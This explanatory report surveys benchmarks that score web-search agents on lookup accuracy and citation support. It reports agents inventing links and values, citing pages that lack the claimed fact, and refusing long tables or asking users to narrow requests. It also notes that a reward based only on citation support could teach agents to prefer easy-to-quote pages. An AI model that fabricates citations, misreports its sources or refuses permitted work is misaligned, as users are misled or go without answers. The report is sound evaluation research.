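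The scoring trees have 50 nodes on average and 603 at most. A language model extracts names, prices and web addresses from the answer, then compares each statement with the text and a screenshot of the cited page. OpenAI's deep-research product had the highest average tree score of the ten systems tested, 0.54, and a perfect score on 28% of tasks. People, tested on a subset of 30 tasks, averaged 0.79 and had a perfect score 54% of the time.

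Attribution checks often failed because the agent gave a wrong address. One open-source agent made up an Amazon link without visiting Amazon. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, found the right page about a fellowship but reported an address that differed by a few words. A reader who followed that link could not have known that the agent had seen the correct page.

To test the scoring programs, an evaluator repeated 720 of their checks by hand and disagreed with 35. An experienced developer of such programs reviewed the disagreements with the evaluator and concluded that the evaluator had been wrong in 27 cases and the program in 7. In 4 of those 7, the relevant text was in a collapsed section of the page that the program could not read. In the remaining case, two sources gave different years. The researchers put the programs' accuracy at 99%, but the review covered only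 disagreements, so it would have missed any mistake that the evaluator and the program both made.

### A new search for each claim: PeopleSearchBench

A cited page may be missing or inadequate even when good evidence exists elsewhere. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), which tests services that find people for recruiting, sales and similar purposes, uses a judge that runs its own web searches. A language model first splits each of the 119 queries into separate criteria. For example, a request for senior machine-learning engineers at Google in the Bay Area is split into role, current employer and location. The judge then searches for evidence on each criterion and gives 1 if the person meets it, 0.5 if the person partly meets it, and 0 if the search finds nothing or finds contrary evidence. The person's relevance score is the average across the criteria.

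An engineer who met the first two criteria but lived in New York would score 0.67. The benchmark counts anyone who scores at least 0.5 as qualified, so this engineer would qualify despite failing one of the user's criteria. Averages are useful for ranking candidates, but a lookup needs a separate judgment on each criterion.

On 200 pairs of a person and a query, the judge agreed with two human annotators on 86.5% of criteria and on 93% of decisions about who qualified. The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, as 0.84 for criteria and 0.88 for qualification. The 0.88 can't be right, because 93% agreement allows a kappa of at most about 0.86 when there are only two possible labels. The paper also dates the tests to January 2025, before the judge model it names, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, existed.

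The makers of Lessie, one of the four services tested, helped write the benchmark. Lessie came first with 65.2 points out of 100, ahead of Exa with 55.0, Claude Code with 46.0 and Juicebox with 45.8. A third of the total depends on how useful the returned profiles are, and the researchers acknowledge that this part may favour services that explain each match. Lessie still led when they left this part out. They also warn that the judge may underrate people with little presence on the web, and the same presumably applies to small private companies.

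*AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that can browse, requires the judge to open the relevant references first. If they are insufficient, the judge may search for facts, but not for a link that the agent was supposed to supply. Anything the judge still can't verify scores 0. These rules separate checking whether a value is true from checking whether the agent cited it as required.

### The Vellmark answer without its key

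The Vellmark answer scores 5/7 on support alone, as before, and 6/7 when checked against the key. The totals are close, but the two methods give different results for three cells.

| Value | Against the key | Cited page only | With a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: Leeds | Wrong | Accepted | Depends on whether the search finds the new address |
| Employees: 240 | Right | Rejected | Accepted if the search finds a page with the figure |
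| Chief executive: Tomas Reyd | Right | Rejected | Accepted if the search finds a page that names him |

The stricter standard, "right and supported", gives 4/8 instead of 5/7 because it counts the missing revenue in the denominator and rejects the headquarters. A scorer can reject the headquarters only if they know that the company has moved.

A tree like those in *Mind2Web 2* might also miss the mistake. If the tree had one node per attribute, and each node required a value and a page that states it, the answer would score 5/8. It would score 4/8 only if the tree's writer had looked up the headquarters first or had required an up-to-date source.

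### When the page itself is wrong

Min and colleagues found a real case similar to the Leeds directory example. Perplexity's assistant repeated a claim from Wikipedia that Sajid Nadiadwala had won several awards for a first-time director for the film *Kick*. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia correctly listed only one, and the news article cited for the claim did not support it. A checker that opened only the first Wikipedia passage would have accepted the false claim.

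Training an agent on such a score could also teach it to prefer pages that are easy to quote. If the reward depends only on whether the cited source supports the answer, the agent gets the same reward for citing a directory that plainly states "Leeds" as for citing a recent company filing that gives York. The reward therefore provides no incentive to look for the better source.

A task can reduce this risk by stating which sources count, as WANDR does when it requires an authoritative page for each appointment. For Vellmark, the user could ask for a headquarters address from a company document less than a year old. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark of everyday search tasks, instead scores reference quality separately from whether the references agree with the claims. The systems it tested did poorly on both, especially on reference quality.

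Another approach is to require more than one source. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) sets out six layers of checks. The lowest only requires each main claim to cite an existing document on the right topic. Higher layers test whether independent sources back the claim, whether the answer deals with conflicts between them, and whether it overstates the evidence. An answer can pass the lowest layer by citing a page that does not prove the claim, so a score that only counts cited claims may mean very little.

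*Mind2Web 2*, by contrast, requires only one supporting source. In the disputed case from its review, the agent gave the year 2016 and cited two pages, one with 2016 and the other with 2017, and the program accepted the answer. Requiring both pages to agree would have flagged the conflict, but agreement is reassuring only if the pages are independent. Business directories often copy one another, so three listings in Leeds may all come from a single outdated entry.

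### Completeness without a list

Missing facts are easier to spot in lookups than in biographies because the user has listed the attributes. A grader can see that Vellmark's revenue is missing without knowing the figure. It is harder to check whether "not available" was the right answer, since there is no cited page to open. A new search could disprove it by finding a figure, but finding nothing wouldn't fully confirm it.

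Scoring is harder when one attribute has many values, such as a company's subsidiaries or all its past chief executives. In *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that checking whether a list is complete requires a complete list, which may be practically impossible to compile. They asked whether the virtual singer KAF had ever hosted a radio show and, if so, which show had the most episodes. One annotator found no show, another found a short series, and a more systematic search later found several longer ones. If the second annotator's answer had become the key, a scorer would have marked down an agent that correctly found the longer series.

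Wu and colleagues avoid needing a complete list by asking for the one song by an artist whose title produces a given MD5 hash, rather than for all the artist's songs. An MD5 hash is a string of characters that a program calculates from a text. A search engine can't find the title from the hash, so the agent has to collect the songs and test each one, but checking its answer takes an instant. If there are *N* songs and the agent tests *T* of them, it finds all of *k* hidden targets with a probability of roughly (*T*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup>. An agent that tests half the songs will therefore find a single target half the time, and both of two targets about a quarter of the time. This measures how thoroughly an agent searches, but it doesn't show whether a particular list of Vellmark's subsidiaries is complete.

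For real lists, researchers can build a substitute key by pooling what several searchers find. *Table-as-Search* (2026) merges verified results from commercial systems, the researchers' own agents and human experts, and adds new results as they come in. *Beyond Precision* (2026) similarly estimates recall using reference facts extracted from documents retrieved for the question. Both methods measure completeness only against what has already been found, so an agent can get full marks despite missing a subsidiary that every earlier search also missed.

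An easier substitute is to set a target number of facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Recall@K, which compares the number of supported facts with a target *K* and gives no extra credit beyond it. With *K* set to 8, the Vellmark answer would score 5/8. But a count does not show which facts are present, and an agent could reach eight with well-supported but trivial facts about laboratory balances.

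The choice of *K* can also penalise a complete answer. *PeopleSearchBench* calculates coverage from the number of qualified people found, up to a target of ten, but some of its queries ask for all the co-founders of a company. Under this formula, an agent that correctly named both founders of a two-founder company would score only 20% for coverage.

Some requests have no complete list of correct answers, even in principle. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the example of traditional dishes that use a certain ingredient. A good answer has to name enough dishes but no particular one, so two answers with no dish in common may be equally good. The paper therefore proposes rubrics that group facts and rank them by importance instead of requiring each one. A request for Vellmark's main competitors is similar, and the scorer has to decide how many names are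 enough.

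## How many facts do agents get right, and why is the whole answer rarely right?

WideSearch scores rose considerably between 2025 and late 2026, but even the better systems complete only about one table in five. Wong and colleagues gave several models a search tool and a page-reading tool and ran them four times on all 200 tasks. Each model worked first as a single agent and then as a team, in which a main agent split the task among helpers. In the 2025 preprint, a team running on OpenAI's o3 had the highest success rate, 5.1%, with an item F1 of 57.3%. A team running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher item F1, 62.2%, but completed only 3.6% of the tables. The later conference version reports a best success rate of 7%. According to a Paper Notes summary of that version, a team running on GPT-5 achieved this rate, and GPT-5 as a single agent reached 6.9%.

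People working alone don't do very well either. Wong and colleagues asked ten people to complete two tasks each, with no time limit and any tools they liked, including AI assistants. The participants got 4 of the 20 tables (20%) entirely right, with an item F1 of 82.4%. With so few tables, the true rate of fully correct tables could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. Wong and colleagues also say that several people checking one another's work can reach nearly 100%, but the answer keys were made in much the same way, so close agreement is to be expected.

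By August 2026, a model had done about as well as these individuals. *WideSearch search results on OpenRouter* (OpenRouter, 2026) tested four models through OpenRouter's service, which gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest item F1, 84.0%, and completed 21 of 100 tables. It could read only search-engine excerpts, and could not open pages or run code. Each question took an average of 2.3 minutes and cost $0.83.

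| Date | Who did the task | Tools | Tasks | Item F1 | Complete tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3, as a team | Search and page reading | 200 | 57.3% | 5.1% |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, as a team | Search and page reading | 200 | 62.2% | 3.6% |
| 2025 | People working alone | Any | 20 | 82.4% | 20% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Perplexity search | Search excerpts only | 100 | 84.0% | 21% |
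| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Parallel search | Search excerpts only | 200 | 80.6% | 16.5% |

The last row shows OpenRouter's best run on the full set of questions. That run used a different search engine from the 100-question run, so the lower score may be due to the engine, the questions or both. The questions can affect the score. In 2025, the o3 team completed 7.5% of the English tables but only 2.8% of the Chinese ones, which are about twice as large on average.

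GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs less to run than Sol, scored lower in a later test that gave it more tools. *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an October paper on how agents access the web, allowed it up to 100 turns and access to full pages. Luna's item F1 ranged from 66.0% to 78.2%, depending on the software that presented the pages to it, compared with 83.4% from excerpts alone in OpenRouter's runs. The paper doesn't report how many tables Luna completed.

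This does not show that reading full pages is harmful, because the two tests also used different search engines and reasoning settings. Kim and colleagues also blocked pages containing the answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. OpenRouter does not mention such a block, and warns that memorisation of the public questions may inflate scores. But all these figures may be too low for the best agents at the end of 2026, because OpenRouter's snapshot of 21 November still covered only the same four models, and stronger ones have come out since.

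### From one fact to the whole answer

An agent can get most facts right and still rarely produce a perfect answer, because one error makes the whole answer wrong. If each of *n* facts is right with probability *p*, and an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the chance that all of them are right is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance that each fact is right | 5 facts | 10 facts | 20 facts | 100 facts |
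|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 42% | 17% | 3% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | Almost zero |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 37% |

An agent that gets 95% of individual facts right would make at least one mistake in about 40% of answers that contain ten facts. To get 90% of those answers completely right, it would need to be right about 99% of the time on each fact.

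The independence assumption fails badly on WideSearch. If GPT-5.6 Sol got each cell right independently with a probability of 0.84, it would produce a perfect 100-cell table about once in 37 million attempts. It actually got 21 tables out of 100 entirely right. Small tables can't explain this. Only two of the benchmark's 200 answer tables have fewer than 100 cells, so at least 19 of the 21 perfect tables had 100 cells or more.

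The errors must be concentrated in certain tasks. The 21 perfect tables each have an F1 of 100%, so the other 79 must average about 80% for the overall figure to be 84.0%. The pattern is even clearer for Claude Opus 5, which got almost as many tables perfect (20.2%) but had an item F1 of only 68.2%, so its other tables must average about 60%. Some of those may have scored zero because the software couldn't read them, which would lower the average without changing the number of perfect tables.

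An experiment with repeated attempts also suggests that some tasks are much harder than others. Wong and colleagues had Moonshot's Kimi K2 model attempt each question up to 128 times as a single agent. Averaged over all questions, its best attempt had an item F1 of nearly 80%, compared with about 54% for an ordinary run. But it completed fewer than 20% of the tables even once. In ordinary runs, K2 completed 1.1% of the tables. If every table had the same 1.1% chance on each attempt, 128 attempts would have completed about three-quarters of them at least once. Most tables therefore had a much smaller chance than average, and a minority accounted for nearly all the successes.

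Both of those results depend on using the answer key to pick the best attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol has since exceeded both without such selection.

### Why errors cluster

Some failures that Wong and colleagues describe affect many cells at once. In one task, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to list the top five universities in each of five subject areas, along with their overall rankings, websites, application deadlines and fees. It searched for the subject rankings but never for the other details, so it had no evidence for several whole columns. In another, it had to find annual growth rates for the countries of sub-Saharan Africa. Its one broad search led to a World Bank page with figures for the region as a whole. The World Bank also publishes the figures by country, but the model gave up and lost the entire table.

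Other errors affect only one cell. When asked for the minimum grades for a master's programme at Harvard, the same model took a figure from the University of Houston's website and put it in Harvard's row. When its search for the June 2025 entrance fee for Everglades National Park found nothing, the model made up a fee of $15.

Correct answers can also cluster. If a single company register entry contained all eight facts about Vellmark, an agent that found the entry would probably get all of them right. If the agent mistook another firm for Vellmark, most of its values would be wrong.

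When errors cluster in this way, *p*<sup>*n*</sup> underestimates the chance of a perfect answer. If all the facts were right or wrong together, that chance would be *p*. For ten facts at 95% each, the range is therefore from 60% to 95%. Suppose four out of five requests are easy, with each fact right 99% of the time, and the fifth is hard, with each fact right 79% of the time. The average is still 95%, but about 74% of the ten-fact answers would be perfect. Users therefore can't tell from average accuracy how likely a particular answer is to be perfect, especially if they don't know whether the request is easy.

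Item F1 is also only a rough stand-in for *p*, because it penalizes missing values as well as wrong ones. In an example from OpenRouter, the task was to list the abortion clinics operating in 2024 within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California, with each clinic's county, address, phone number and Saturday hours. The answer key has six clinics and five columns, which makes 30 cells. The model listed only three of the clinics but got 14 of their 15 cells right. Its precision was 93% and its recall 47%, for an F1 of 62%. If the user had asked about only those three clinics, the same answer would have been 93% right.

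The scoring rules for row names and unreadable tables also make F1 differ from *p*, and the average weights every task equally, regardless of size. None of this explains the perfect tables. Even if each cell had a 93% chance of being right, independent errors would leave fewer than one in a thousand 100-cell tables perfect.

### Agents leave facts out

In every part of Wong and colleagues' tests, recall was well below precision. Claude Sonnet 4, working as a single agent, had a precision of 67.4% and a recall of 55.3%. For every 100 cells required, it gave only about 82, of which about 55 were right and 27 wrong.

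Besides incomplete searches, Wong and colleagues found more basic reasons for missing data. Some models called their tools incorrectly, or filled their context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) before finishing. Others refused to answer on the grounds that the table would be too long, or asked the user to narrow the question. A short lookup would avoid the length problem, but an agent could still miss an attribute by never searching for it.

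Recall has improved more than precision since then, but it is still lower. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of several agents running on GLM-5 and reported an item precision of 83.9% and a recall of 79.7%, taking the best of three runs per task. The best-of-four figures for the Claude Sonnet 4 team in 2025 were 81.2% and 71.7%.

SearchOS keeps a record of which cells are filled, uncertain or missing, and sends agents to fill the gaps. It can run eight agents at once, with up to 20 searches each and a total time limit of 30 minutes. Its precision was only 1.0 points higher than that of GLM-5 working as a simple single agent, but its recall was 9.5 points higher. One would expect recall to improve more, because the system looks for empty cells, and an empty cell is easier to notice than a wrong value.

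### More agents and more searching

Having several agents does not by itself explain that gain, and the way SearchOS coordinates them probably matters more than their number. Zhang and colleagues also tested three other multi-agent systems on the same model, which had item F1 scores of 73.8% to 76.0%. A single agent that planned its work before starting scored 75.2%. SearchOS scored 80.3%, or 78.3% without its library of ready-made search methods.

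In Wong and colleagues' tests, working as a team raised every model's item F1 by 3 to 7 points. Success rates changed less. No model gained more than two points, and one lost slightly. The teams also made roughly two to four times as many searches, so part of their advantage may have come from searching more. A request about one company leaves less work to divide. Separate agents could look up Vellmark's revenue and its headquarters, but they would have to check that they were reading about the same firm.

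OpenRouter ran the same models with different limits, so its results show the effect of extra searching more directly. All of these runs used Perplexity's search engine. A turn here is one round of the agent's search loop.

| Model | Search limit | Item F1 | Complete tables | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 turn | 79.8% | 13.0% | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 turns | 81.4% | 18.0% | $0.45 |
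| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 turns | 84.0% | 21.0% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 turn | 71.1% | 11.0% | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 turns | 80.0% | 18.0% | $0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25 turns | 83.4% | 22.0% | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 turn | 65.8% | 10.0% | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 turns | 67.8% | 13.1% | $0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 turns | 68.2% | 20.2% | $2.14 |

Many of the runs had only about 100 questions, so a difference of a few complete tables could be chance. But OpenRouter tested eleven combinations of model and search engine with limits of 1 turn and 25 turns, and the higher limit raised both item F1 and the number of complete tables in all eleven. For Claude Opus 5, the share of complete tables doubled while item F1 rose by only 2.4 points. A few extra correct cells can complete a table that was already nearly right, so a small improvement in item F1 may help a user more than it appears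 to.

The choice of search engine had an effect of similar size. At 25 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol had an item F1 of 84.0% with Perplexity and 77.4% with Exa, although some runs with different engines covered different numbers of questions.

GPT-5.6 Sol probably remembered many of the values, because it scored nearly 80% after a single turn, and the excerpts from one turn are unlikely to contain most of the values in tables this large. Wong and colleagues filtered out only the questions that a model available in 2025 could answer completely from memory, and a newer model may remember much more. If so, these scores overstate how well it would do on an obscure company such as Vellmark, whose details it is unlikely to have memorised.

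### Finding the rows but not completing them

A lookup about a named company mostly involves filling in attributes. *Ko-WideSearch*, the Korean benchmark of 228 tables, scores this separately from finding the entities. Its tables are much smaller than those in WideSearch, with a median of 14 to 21 rows depending on the difficulty level. Twenty models each had one attempt per table and could search, open pages and find text within them for up to 30 rounds.

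The benchmark's "Item-F1" is not comparable with the WideSearch score of the same name. It measures only whether the agent found the right rows, whereas a separate column score measures the attributes in the rows it found. These are the results for two of the strongest models:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right rows found (F1) | 92.8% | 94.6% |
| Attributes right in the rows found (F1) | 74.3% | 75.6% |
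| Whole rows right (F1) | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| Whole tables right | 19.3% | 15.8% |

The models found nearly all the entities but got about a quarter of the attributes wrong. For Claude Opus 4.7, 66% of tables had essentially the right rows but at least one wrong cell, and only 18% failed at an earlier stage. Weaker models failed at an earlier stage more often. GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-Chat got the rows substantially wrong in about half of the tables, and Claude Haiku 4.5 returned no usable table in 24% of cases.

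Unlike in WideSearch, the models were about as likely to add rows that didn't belong as to omit rows that did. In a separate run, GPT-5.5 had a row precision of 85% and a recall of 86%. Omitting rows may therefore be mainly a problem in very large tables. In a short lookup, wrong values are probably the greater concern.

The row score is the closest of these measures to a lookup about a single entity, because it requires every attribute of that entity to be right. GPT-5.5 got only 53.7% of rows fully right, even though the tables average just 3.4 attributes per row. If its errors were independent, a 74.3% chance of getting each attribute right would make only about 36% of such rows fully right. The higher actual figure suggests that errors cluster within rows too, although part of the difference comes from mixing narrow tables with wide ones.

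A real lookup of one company would probably go better than this. The agent had 30 rounds for a whole table, or about two per row, whereas an agent asked only about Vellmark could use all 30 on that company. The benchmark also leaves out tables that a model could reproduce from memory, which makes it harder than looking up a famous company.

The number of attributes (columns) matters more than the number of entities (rows). Across all models, the average row score was 35.4% for tables of 8 to 15 rows and 35.0% for tables of more than 30. GPT-5.5's score fell from 58.9% on the easy tables, which have a median of three columns, to 48.1% on the hard ones, which have a median of seven. The hard tables also require combinations such as every province in each of two elections, so the extra columns may not account for the whole drop. GPT-5.5 scored 75.1% when one page held the entire table and 50.8%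 when it had to consult several. All the single-page tables were in the easy group, which exaggerates the effect, but the result is consistent with lookups being harder when the facts are spread across several pages.

Models that searched more did not score higher. Qwen3.6 averaged 66 tool calls per table and completed 16% of rows, while GPT-5.5 averaged 33 calls. This is consistent with OpenRouter's finding that more searching helps, because OpenRouter compared the same model under different limits. A weak model may search more because it isn't finding what it needs.

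Three models that the study examined in more detail got 58% of dates and 56% of names right, but only 49% of free-text values, such as descriptions. The scorer compares free text by fixed rules, so it may reject correct answers that are worded differently. To check this, the study had a judge model review the rejected names, places and free-text values. The judge accepted 35% of those from GPT-5.5. After the study recalculated row scores for nine models, they rose by 0.8 to 4.9 points, so strict matching explains only a small part of the failure to complete rows.

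## How often does the cited source fail to support the fact?

Estimates for agents that search the web range from about 6% to 61%. The range is wide partly because the agents differ and partly because each audit defines claims and failures differently. High accuracy on WideSearch and similar benchmarks doesn't show that the cited sources support the facts, because these benchmarks compare values with an answer key without checking the cited pages.

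### Links to pages that never existed

The crudest failure is a link that leads nowhere. Rao and colleagues applied their archive test to answers from ten commercial systems. The questions came from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks by Du and colleagues (2025), which is a different benchmark from FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the cited addresses did not open. Between 3.0% and 13.3% also had no archived copy and so had probably never existed. Five of the ten systems show the pattern:

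| System | Addresses cited | Did not open | Probably never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

None of the dead links from GPT-4o had an archived copy. About two-thirds of those from OpenAI's deep-research product did, which suggests that the product retrieved real pages from a partly outdated search index.

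Rao and colleagues also report that deep-research agents fabricate a larger share of addresses than ordinary models with search, 10.7% against 4.8%. But the study tested only two agents, and Google's supplied almost three-quarters of the addresses. OpenAI's agent fabricated a smaller share than the ordinary models did on average.

In a second test, three models answered expert questions in 32 fields and cited 168,021 web addresses, of which 8.2% did not open. The share that did not open was lowest for business questions, at 5.4%, and highest for theology, at 11.4%. Company lookups most resemble the business questions.

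Dead links are fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, an 83-line program that requests each address, looks up missing pages in the archive, and labels the address as live, dead, probably fabricated or unknown. Three models used it to check and replace their own citations on 435 of the expert questions. The share of addresses confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still broken.

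The remaining rates are probably a little too low, because the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, for example when a site blocked automated visits. The researchers opened 600 of these addresses in an automated browser and found that 11% were dead, which would add roughly one or two percentage points to the rates.

The tool does not check whether the linked page contains the fact. If an agent replaced the invented link for Vellmark's chief executive with a link to the company's home page, the new link would pass even if his name did not appear on that page.

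### Working links to pages that lack the fact

Most unsupported citations lead to a real page on the right subject. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. A program then split each report into sentences and matched them with citations. If a citation stood at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to the uncited sentences before it. Each pairing of a sentence with a cited page went through three pass-or-fail tests:

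- **Link:** the address returns a readable page.
- **Relevance:** a judge model finds that the page is on the same topic as the sentence.
- **Fact check:** a judge model finds that the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

| Model | Questions with a cited report | Link works | Relevant | Passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
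| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
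| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the fact check. A working link to a page on the right topic is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the fact. The three open models often failed to produce a cited report, so their rates are based on few reports.

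The name "fact check" is misleading, because a true statement fails if the cited page does not contain it. The judge passes a sentence if the page supports it or is consistent with it, and fails it if the page contradicts it, does not mention the fact or leaves the judge uncertain. GPT-5.4's 47.7% therefore does not measure how many of its statements were false, and the paper does not report how many of the failures were contradictions.

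The result also depends on how much of each page the judge saw. For the relevance test, the researchers cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, but they state no limit for the fact check. If the same cut applied there, the judge would have marked any fact past that point as absent, and the pass rates would be too low. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they do not report how often they agreed with it.

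The study used 130 questions, but each model may have answered fewer. Every percentage in the first column is possible with 30 questions, but some, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130. If each model produced only about 30 reports, a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that they differ.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sources that do not exist as described from real sources that do not support the claim. The test starts from 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model, playing the user, asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. A judge picks out individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads their text, including PDF files. Either failure counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the paper on SimpleQA,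 a test of short factual questions, for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but the test it describes requires answers that do not change over time.

For each of the first three fields, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the questions and sampled up to five claims from each answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per model. These are the shares of claims that failed:

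| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 30.6% |

The paper's averages, 38.2% and 30.2% with search, also include programming. The table leaves programming out because the judge did not check citations in that field, but looked for invented software packages and functions in the whole response.

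Search more than halved Claude's failures but did not reduce GPT-5.2's failures on legal questions. It reduced bad sources by a larger proportion than unsupported content. On the research questions, the share of claims with a bad source fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. The share whose content the source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models struggled because they could not open PDF files from search results. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, so part of Claude's lead may come from choosing sources it could read.

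Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again in later answers in the same conversation. So a user who asks Vellmark's agent a follow-up question may get the same bad citation again, and the repetition doesn't show that the citation is correct.

### When the agent searches more

Onweller and colleagues also repeated the three tests on two models under seven limits on the number of tool calls, such as searches.

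| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, passes fact check | Claude Opus 4.6, passes fact check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The pass rate fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls. At every limit, over 92% of the links still worked and over 92% of the pages were relevant.

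The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model with more passages to combine is more likely to confuse them. The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, which is that a model with 150 calls may write a longer report, with more specific statements and more sentences for each citation. The program that assigns citations would then test more sentences against pages that the model wasn't citing for them.

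Some of the samples were probably small too. The paper gives no sample sizes for this experiment, but the reported percentages imply minimum sizes. Claude's percentages at 10 and 100 calls are possible with as few as 39 and 46 citations, and with samples that small, the drop from 74% to 59% could be chance. GPT-5.4's percentages at 10 and 150 calls require at least 98 and 120 citations, and with samples of that size, the drop from 46% to 17% is too large to dismiss as chance.

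This result can hold even though models in OpenRouter's runs filled more cells correctly when they could search more. With more searching, a model may find more true values but also cite the wrong page for more of them. Neither study measured both correctness and support, so this explanation is a guess.

### Figures about named companies

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), from the bank JPMorgan Chase, is the audit closest to a company lookup. In it, four deep-research agents wrote investment reports on 25 large American companies. Each agent wrote two sets of reports, following the layouts of two professional research firms. Reports averaged about 19 to 30 claims, and at least 80% of the claims were numeric, such as revenue, share counts and dates.

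A model split each report into single claims, and GPT-4.1 compared each claim with the text of the cited page. If the software could not extract the text, GPT-4o searched the web for the cited source. Each claim received one of three verdicts: the page supported it, the page did not contain it, or it could not be checked because the link was too general, led to changing content or did not open.

| Agent and layout | Supported | Not on the page | Could not be checked |
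|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, firm A | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI, firm B | 83.0% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity, firm A | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Perplexity, firm B | 81.0% | 17.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini, firm A | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemini, firm B | 45.0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Grok, firm A | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |
| Grok, firm B | 40.6% | 45.7% | 13.7% |

Haque and colleagues write in their discussion that citations fail to verify 10% to 20% of claims, but their results show 14% to 59% when both kinds of failure are counted. The 10% to 20% range matches only the share of claims that were not on the cited page, and only for the three agents other than Grok.

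Cited pages supported numeric claims less often than descriptive ones in seven of the eight sets of reports. In the firm A layout, Perplexity's cited pages supported 89% of its descriptive claims but only 74% of its numeric ones. This is a concern for lookups, where most of the requested facts are numbers, names and dates.

The paper's examples show how different the failures can be:

- An agent wrote that the British competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon's marketplace in February 2024. The cited government page dates the closure to 3 November.
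- Another claim put the price of Synopsys's takeover of Ansys at about $35 billion. The figure is right, but the cited press release never existed.
- A third claim gave Amazon about 10.6 billion shares outstanding. Other evidence supports the number, but the cited article does not mention it.

Only the first of these would mislead a reader about the fact. The other two match the examples of Vellmark's chief executive and headcount, where the value is right but the citation is useless.

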